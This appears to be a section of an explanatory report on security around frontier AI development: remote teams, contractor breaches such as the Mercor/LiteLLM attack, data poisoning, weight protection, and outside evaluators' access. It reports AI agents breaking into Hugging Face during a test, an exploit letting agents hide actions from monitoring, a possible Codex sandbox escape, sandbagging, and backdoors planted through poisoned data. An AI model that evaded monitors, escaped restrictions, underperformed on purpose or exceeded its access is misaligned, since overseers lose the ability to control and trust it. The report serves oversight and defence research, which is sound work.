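| Herbsleb and Mockus | Correlation | Telephone software in the 1990s, with older tools |
| Brucks and Levav | Randomised experiments | Short meetings between two people |
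| Yang and colleagues | Natural experiment | A whole company sent home during a pandemic |
| Lin and colleagues | Correlation | Mostly academic teams, over six decades |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Natural experiment | Young engineers at a retailer |
| Bloom and colleagues | Randomised trial | Two days at home, with teams otherwise together |

The developers' own choices are weak evidence too. A company may want people in the office for security, because it has already paid for the building, or because its founder prefers a full office. It may open a foreign office because a famous researcher refuses to move. If successful developers share a habit, it may have helped them succeed, or they may have been able to afford it because they were already successful.

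People who favour putting a team in one room can fairly argue that frontier research has nearly every feature that makes working apart difficult. Plans change from day to day, small parts depend on each other, and much of the knowledge is new and unwritten. In both experiments and natural experiments, people who met in person had more ideas and gave each other more feedback. An extra bug may also matter far more in a training run than on a shopping site. If distance made judgement even slightly worse, the effect on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars could cost more than office space for the whole team.

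The best argument for a spread-out team is that it can recruit better people. Lin and colleagues' adjusted figures show a 3% to 4% loss, but they compare work by the same people, so they leave out the chance to recruit someone better. For papers, a remote team would make up that loss if its wider choice of colleagues raised its chance of a breakthrough by about 5%. Adding a rare specialist who will not leave Zurich seems likely to raise it by more than that. A second site also lets people watch a run overnight without losing sleep, and experienced engineers may get more of their own work done.

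These arguments conflict less if a developer spreads out its teams rather than the members of each team. The American engineers lost feedback when even one teammate was elsewhere. A developer with offices in London and San Francisco can avoid much of that loss by keeping each team in one city, with enough senior people in both places to teach the juniors. The difficulty then arises where the teams' work has to fit together, which is where Lucent's engineers had the most trouble. The people responsible for fitting it together are the ones to send across the Atlantic for a few weeks, preferably before the run starts.

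## What can leak or be tampered with through a contractor?

A developer's secrets can leak through a contractor even when her work is excellent. Thieves may break into the vendor that stores her work, or a rival may buy the vendor. She may have been hired under someone else's name. She may also sabotage the work so that the finished model misbehaves in a way she has chosen.

Vendors hold instructions for labellers, finished training data and many messages about both. They seldom hold a model's weights, because tasks such as writing a rubric don't require them. A competitor who read a vendor's files could learn which skills a developer is trying to improve and what it considers a good answer. Because developers pay contractors to find requests that a model fails, the files can also reveal the model's weaknesses.

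### The attack on Mercor

LiteLLM is a free, open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day, as Nolan reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Programs that use LiteLLM often hold keys, the long passwords that give one computer access to another. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected such keys from computers that installed the library. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attackers tamper with something many companies use instead of breaking into each company separately.

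Mercor was one of the companies affected. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to contractors, states that an intruder could reach some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but the intruder had about six days to copy files. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor has not confirmed this. The claim is possible, since copying that much in six days takes about 62 megabits a second, which a good home connection can manage. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that customers' datasets had also leaked remained unconfirmed.

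Mercor (2026) reported in June that, by its own findings, the theft affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million registered experts. The company gave no number, and even 1% would be about 50,000 people. Bindley (2026), writing in the Wall Street Journal, had counted at least seven class actions by late April. The plaintiffs, who are seeking damages, alleged that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. If they are right, remote work contributed to the harm, because a vendor that never meets its workers records their interviews and screens instead, and thieves can steal the recordings.

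Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, reported that Meta had indefinitely stopped all its projects with Mercor and that other developers were reconsidering theirs. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Meta resumed work with Mercor. Mercor announced in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Two weeks later, the headline of Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) described Mercor as having lost Meta's business because of the breach, and on 22 July 茄子 wrote that the work had not resumed. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or may have measured the increase from a month that favoured its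 claim. The press accounts are more specific, so the pause probably lasted at least until late July. Neither company has publicly announced an end to it.

Mercor has since audited the outside software it uses, and it now replaces its keys regularly and has its systems monitored around the clock. A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, shows why replacing keys matters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the project published by mistake in May. The project deleted the file containing it but never cancelled the key. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Earlier malicious LiteLLM releases may have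 exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

A more dependable defence is to leave less data with the vendor, because thieves who break into its systems can't take what it never stored. Mercor says the damage to its customers was limited because many of them have contractors work on the customer's own platform.

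Information stolen from a contractor may help someone break in elsewhere. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of that report, one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not confirm the access itself, so the story depends on Bloomberg's reporting. Even if Bloomberg is right,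 the group could only use the model and did not have its weights.

### Files that anyone could open

Contractors can expose confidential files without any theft. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* puts the total at 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Sharing a link is the quickest way to give files to thousands of workers who have no company account and may not stay long. Individual accounts take longer to set up, but they let the vendor see who opened each file and remove access when a worker leaves.

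Strangers could edit some of the files as well as read them. No one has reported such edits, but a stranger who altered a labelling guideline could have misled every labeller who followed it, without being hired.

Developers also send their users' private information to contractors. Four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they often saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). This exposure required no breach, because reading the conversations was their job. Removing personal details before the conversations leave the company would prevent most of it, though software will miss some details.

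Work done by employees can leak too. In 2026 hackers used a Meta employee's stolen credential to copy software code and business data from the company's GitHub repositories, according to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*. The copied data included personal data on about 1,500 people, mostly Meta employees in the United States.

### Vendors that also serve rivals

A vendor that works for several developers knows what all of them are buying, which none of the developers knows. It can see, for example, when one of them suddenly orders thousands of chemistry problems. Contracts can forbid the vendor to pass on one customer's data, but a project manager will still remember which kind of rubric worked, and she may use that knowledge with the next customer without thinking of it as a secret.

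Developers accepted this until June 2025, when Meta bought a stake in Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. TechBriefly valued the deal at $14.8 billion. Scale promised to stay independent and protect its customers' data. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year and was already talking to Scale's competitors.

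OpenAI, which press accounts often mention alongside Google, told Bloomberg that it had begun winding down its work with Scale months before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Google's decision is therefore better evidence of how developers react to a change of owner. Nobody had shown that Scale passed anything to Meta, and Google was apparently responding to what the new owner might want.

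Meta continued to share vendors with its rivals. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that some Meta researchers preferred data from Surge and Mercor to Scale's, which helps explain why the attack on Mercor affected Meta seven months later.

A developer can divide a project among several vendors so that none of them sees the whole. But each new vendor is another place to break into. If every vendor has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach among n vendors is

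P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of being breached, an invented figure, and that breaches are independent. Splitting the work equally among five vendors raises the chance of at least one breach from 5% to 23%, but each breach exposes only a fifth of the work, so the average amount exposed stays the same. Splitting helps if the parts reveal little until someone combines them, as with a training plan, but does harm if any single part gives away the secret, such as the name of an unannounced product. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a poisoned library like LiteLLM can hit all five vendors at once.

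### Hired under a false name

American authorities have warned since 2022 about North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. In a joint advisory that May, the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI described thousands of such workers, whose wages help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. Typically a worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity, and the employer posts a laptop to an American address. An accomplice there plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad while appearing to be in the United States.

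Christina Chapman, who kept dozens of these laptops in her Arizona home, helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies. A court sentenced her in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Most of the workers seem to want the salary, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it.

Two cases come close to AI development. In June 2025 the Justice Department described workers who had obtained export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A year earlier the security firm KnowBe4 hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. His new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The firm cut him off and says he obtained no data.

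Neither company is a frontier developer or a data vendor, and the official notices and cases from 2022 to 2025 do not publicly identify any such company as a victim. This is weak evidence that none was targeted successfully, because prosecutors usually leave employers unnamed and a company may never discover that it hired an impostor. Data vendors do attract simpler kinds of fraud. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that Scale had struggled to keep people who submitted worthless work off a project meant for experts.

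Remote hiring creates this risk with employees as well as contractors. An employer can reduce it by having each recruit collect their work laptop in person and show identification. The cost of a trip is trivial for an engineer who will see training code, but it may exceed the pay of someone hired to grade answers for two weeks, so vendors rely on online checks. The developer then has to arrange the work so that an impostor could do little harm.

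Meeting someone in person confirms who they are but doesn't show what they will do later. Linwei Ding worked for Google under his own name and uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

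### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to make a model misbehave later. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines what a dishonest labeller could achieve. The researchers altered part of a set of human comparisons so that a secret trigger would make the model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy in recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The main model was harder to corrupt, as the backdoor survived the full RLHF process only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

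Whether one person could supply 5% of the data depends on how widely a developer spreads the work. Meta used more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, so the attacker would have had to supply about 70,000 of them. At one a minute, that is 29 weeks of full-time work. But WebGPT's five busiest contractors each supplied roughly 10% of its data, so any of them might have been able to do it. A developer can make such an attack harder by capping each labeller's share.

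Rando and Tramèr tested models with up to 13 billion weights and assumed that the poisoned examples got past any checks. Their percentages may not hold for today's much larger models, or for training that relies more on rubrics and RL environments. Someone who writes an environment's scoring code might need far fewer dishonest contributions than a labeller would, although their experiments did not test this. If several developers share an environment, corrupted scoring code could affect all their models.

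In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, questioned whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs should be measured as a percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted different numbers of poisoned documents in their training text. About 250 documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

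The main backdoor in these pretraining tests only made the model produce gibberish when triggered, which is fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues do not know whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to contract work, also suggested that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This does not directly contradict Rando and Tramèr, because learning from comparisons involves two models, and the second may not pick up what the first learned.

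Small numbers make poisoned items harder to find. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the data, the probability that they see none of k poisoned items is

P(see none) = (1 − f)ᵏ

If a dataset contains 250 poisoned items, a reviewer who reads 1% of it has an 8% chance of seeing none of them, and one who reads 0.1% has a 78% chance. Pretraining text runs to trillions of words, so nobody can read even 0.1% of it, and developers have to depend on software to check it. Contract work is much easier to check. *Safe RLHF* reports reading at least 10% of each batch, and at that rate a reviewer would almost certainly see some of the 250 items.

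A reviewer who sees a poisoned item may take its strange label for an honest mistake and correct only that item. She is more likely to suspect tampering if records of who labelled each item let her check the labeller's other work. A developer can also compare two small models, one trained with a vendor's data and one without, but this will expose a backdoor only if the tests happen to include its trigger.

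Both studies are experiments, and no case of a contractor planting a backdoor in a frontier model is publicly known. But successful backdoors would be hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about how often anyone has tried.

### Who may handle the weights?

The most influential guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

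| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. They thought companies could not yet achieve the fifth and highest level, and would probably need government help to do so. RAND condensed the advice in *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights* later that year, and the SL5 Task Force has since worked on what the fifth level would involve. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels when recommending protection for models with particular dangerous abilities.

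Anthropic described its own measures in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 controls. Two people have to approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on staff computers, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The speed limit works because weights are so large. The time needed to copy them is

time = size / permitted speed

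Limiting how fast data can leave its network gives a company time to notice if someone is copying its model. As an illustration, copying a one-terabyte model at 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days. Copying a labelling guideline would take only a second, so secrets held by vendors need other protection.

Anthropic's 2025 standard also covers models that run in a partner's environment, and the company must document how those models meet the same criteria. But the standard explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state, so it does not cover a skilled infiltrator who gets hired and waits for more access.

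OpenAI has tightened its rules on what employees may tell each other. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI also keeps some of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks, requires fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms, and blocks unapproved internet connections.

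No developer publishes a full list of who may handle what. The rules that are public, together with the usual practice of vendors, suggest roughly this division:

| What the work involves | Who does it | Equipment | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks for labellers | Contractors | Their own computers, through a website | Anywhere |
| Guidelines and whole datasets | Employees and selected vendor staff | Accounts that record access | Mostly anywhere |
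| Training code and unreleased methods | Employees on the project | Company devices | Office, or home with restrictions |
| Copying or moving weights | A few employees, with a second person's approval | Closely monitored systems | Guarded data centres |

Most research on a model does not require copying the weights. An engineer can start a training run from home while the weights stay in the data centre, so protecting the weights limits where the machines can be more than where employees can live. Protecting secret methods is a stronger reason to have people work in an office, since anyone could photograph a screen at home.

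### What secrecy costs

Restricting information makes theft harder but also keeps honest people from noticing mistakes. OpenAI's rule for o1 prevented the overheard conversations that make a shared office useful. According to the Financial Times, one person found that staff at first had access to either everything or nothing. The company later gave more people the specific information they needed.

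Poisoned data is especially hard to catch under strict separation, because different people may hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose a vendor's reviewer notices odd labels from one contractor, and a tester at the developer notices that the model sometimes answers a forbidden question. Someone who knew of both could connect them, but each person alone might dismiss what they saw as noise. The two never speak, because the code names used to protect the developer's plans keep the reviewer from knowing who the client is and the tester from knowing which vendor supplied the data.

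Reviewers of safety claims have the same problem, because they can't question an experiment they don't know about. A developer can let them read records on a monitored computer that prevents copying, which limits theft but slows the work. It can also give vendors' staff a way to report suspicious data without learning the client's name.

Someone still needs access to multiple compartments to investigate problems that span them. A small team of employees could do this if it had access to vendors' records, training data and test results. Spies would most want to recruit the members of this team, so their access needs a second person's approval and a record that they cannot alter.

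## How far inside a company must an outside evaluator work?

An outside evaluator with only a chat window can see how a model responds to her requests, but not how the developer trained it or whether employees already use a more capable, unreleased model. To test claims about training or unreleased models, she needs more access to the company. But with more access, a leak could do the developer more harm, so it wants more control over who evaluates its models and what they publish.

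*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send requests and read the answers, may miss rare failures and often cannot explain the ones they find. It makes the case for two further kinds of access. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so auditors can retrain the model or trace how it arrived at an answer. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. One co-author runs Apollo Research, an evaluator that stands to gain from wider access.

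In practice, developers have granted access in steps, and each step lets an evaluator test a different kind of claim.

| Access | What the evaluator can test | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | How the product behaves for its users | What the model could do without safeguards, and what unreleased models can do |
| Early model without safeguards | What the model is able to do, and how much the safeguards prevent | That the released version is no more capable, and that the model was trying |
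| Visible reasoning and checkpoints | Whether the model considers deceiving its testers, and when a behaviour appeared in training | That training has not taught the model to hide such reasoning |
| Internal documents and interviews | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | That the documents are complete and the figures correct |
| A desk and internal tools | Whether employees do what the documents describe | Whatever the developer still withholds |

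### Testing the model itself

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If the public version refuses every question, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking its answers. Testing a version without safeguards can show which is true. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology and cybersecurity testers versions both with and without safeguards. OpenAI also had specialists try whole biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, and judge how much it would help a novice.

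The developer may keep changing the model after the evaluator has finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's safeguards. A model that recognises a test may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To look for this, evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. OpenAI gave this text directly to several evaluators.

Evaluators have since gained access to models that developers use only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR was assessing the danger from AI agents working inside these companies, which tests of released products could easily miss.

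A chain of thought is good evidence only if training did not reward or penalize its content. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down but still act on them. An evaluator cannot tell from a harmless transcript whether this has happened, so she has to ask how the developer trained the model. Access to several training checkpoints helps, because she can look for the point where suspicious reasoning disappeared.

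Some tests are too demanding for most outside evaluators, even with access to the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method rather than repeat the work. OpenAI changed the retraining in response to their comments.

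### Documents and one interview

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Among other dangers, it considered whether a model might poison its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much an evaluator can do with documents and conversations. The review ran from 20 August until publication on 28 October. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report, an internal team's critique of the draft and samples of test data, and METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

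METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected the argument to depend on. One concerned training pressure on the chain of thought, which Anthropic first said had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake. METR would have had trouble discovering it by testing the model, because the question was how far anyone could trust the model's reasoning.

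METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. She or he didn't contradict the checklist in any substantial way, but a single interview is a weak check. If a share p of the informed employees would contradict the company, the chance that k randomly chosen interviewees include none of them is

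P(no contradiction) = (1 − p)ᵏ

If each interview has a 10% chance of revealing a problem, one interview misses it 90% of the time and 20 interviews all miss it about 12% of the time. This calculation applies only if the interviewees are chosen at random. If the developer picks them, 20 interviews may reveal no more than one would.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 would reveal any bad intentions in its reasoning, but considered hidden misbehaviour unlikely in such a limited model. METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three as Anthropic revised its report during the review, although the later list included some new points. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective compute had grown. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information and asked for no changes.

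An evaluator with this kind of access can also reject a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought was poor evidence. The sample was small, which an evaluator could notice without working inside the company. METR also objected to how the survey framed its questions, and its own earlier research had shown that answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated.

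### What a desk adds

Documents are less useful for finding faults their writers didn't know about. For three weeks from 21 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher at OpenAI with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to escape its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

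A good attacker might have found the Codex problem from outside, but testing the public model would not have revealed the monitoring exploit, which involved a system that outsiders never see. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

How much access a developer gives outside evaluators does not determine how much it lets them publish. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They saw far more of the company's systems than METR saw of Anthropic's in 2025, but they could tell the public much less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

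### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

A few days on site may not be enough to understand a large incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated what the agents had done and why. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had two days on site at first. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

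The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's report on the incident. Three people reading one a minute for eight hours a day would get through about an eighth of them in six days. The three investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

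An investigator can check an AI agent's claim by opening the log it refers to. Omissions are harder to catch, because the investigator has to read everything the agent read. The evidence for what the investigators found is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing else happened. More time would have helped, but only up to a point. Greenblatt said the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing and what they are aiming for.

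### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun the work. Six METR staff have office space, company computers and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic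 cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Withholding the architecture could make it harder to judge how much the chain of thought reveals about a model's reasoning. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the models did unusually large amounts of computing between one visible word fragment and the next, since a model that did could reason about complicated things without writing them down. The answer depends at least partly on the architecture. If it is among the details Anthropic withholds, METR must still trust the company on this point.

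CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The top tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

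OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table draws partly on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length.

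| Evaluator | Task | People and time | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Open, apart from set categories | No veto; METR can criticise redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | With approved employees; OpenAI must hear of others first | Two reports, with redaction of confidential material |
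| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL training run | One training run in the first phase | The announced access consists of checkpoints and records | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | With researchers whom OpenAI makes available | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
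| Goodfire at OpenAI | Debugging training runs by studying the model's internals | A team of interpretability researchers | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's terms are strictest about what employees say. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs itself or OpenAI formally confirmed the statement in an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report that the monitor was off. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

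Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models, so the public will learn least about the models it cannot examine itself. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, which may be as informative as the test results.

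### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce states in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

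OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, says assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under September's White House accord, which asked for independent assessment of safety controls but not employee-like access.

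A narrow assessment can still be good. Within its chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Six people with four months may learn more about these claims this way than by investigating the whole company.

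Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the larger gap, and checking compliance was the first job on Amodei's list. An evaluator needs to see ordinary work to judge compliance, since a rule can look perfect on paper while everybody ignores it. Slack and unplanned conversations are among the best evidence for this.

#### The dismissed employees

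The argument sharpened because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

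All three see the November terms as a retreat from the pledge. They know the company well, but they also have a quarrel with it. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, because working on a safety project does not entitle an employee to share company secrets at will. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what the three shared, which is presumably confidential.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right to dismiss those employees. An engineer who is unsure what she may say will probably say less. Anthropic's rule leaves less doubt, because its employees can share anything outside a few named categories. At OpenAI, if an unapproved employee approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must inform the company before any substantial conversation. This requirement may especially discourage the employees with the most to report.

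### Money, friends and the right to choose

A developer can influence evaluators without paying them. OpenAI offers all outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. METR refuses money from AI companies but depends on them for access.

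Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A firm that helps to debug a training run is a poor judge of whether the run was safe, since it would partly be assessing its own work. Goodfire may well still help OpenAI find faults that nobody else could, and refusing such a sum suggests some independence.

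Anthropic has a similar difficulty with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic's criteria call for evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it helps clients adopt Claude, and a harsh evaluation could make Claude harder to sell. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access.

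Friendships between evaluators and company staff may matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve what its friends do, but we can't tell from them whether it would have been harsher without those ties.

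Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Both developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves individual members of some teams. They have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who has seen a developer's methods may later work for a competitor. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assessment principles OpenAI published in September include time for a developer to fix problems before the public hears of them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but that is not a good reason to delay a finding that the company broke its own rules.

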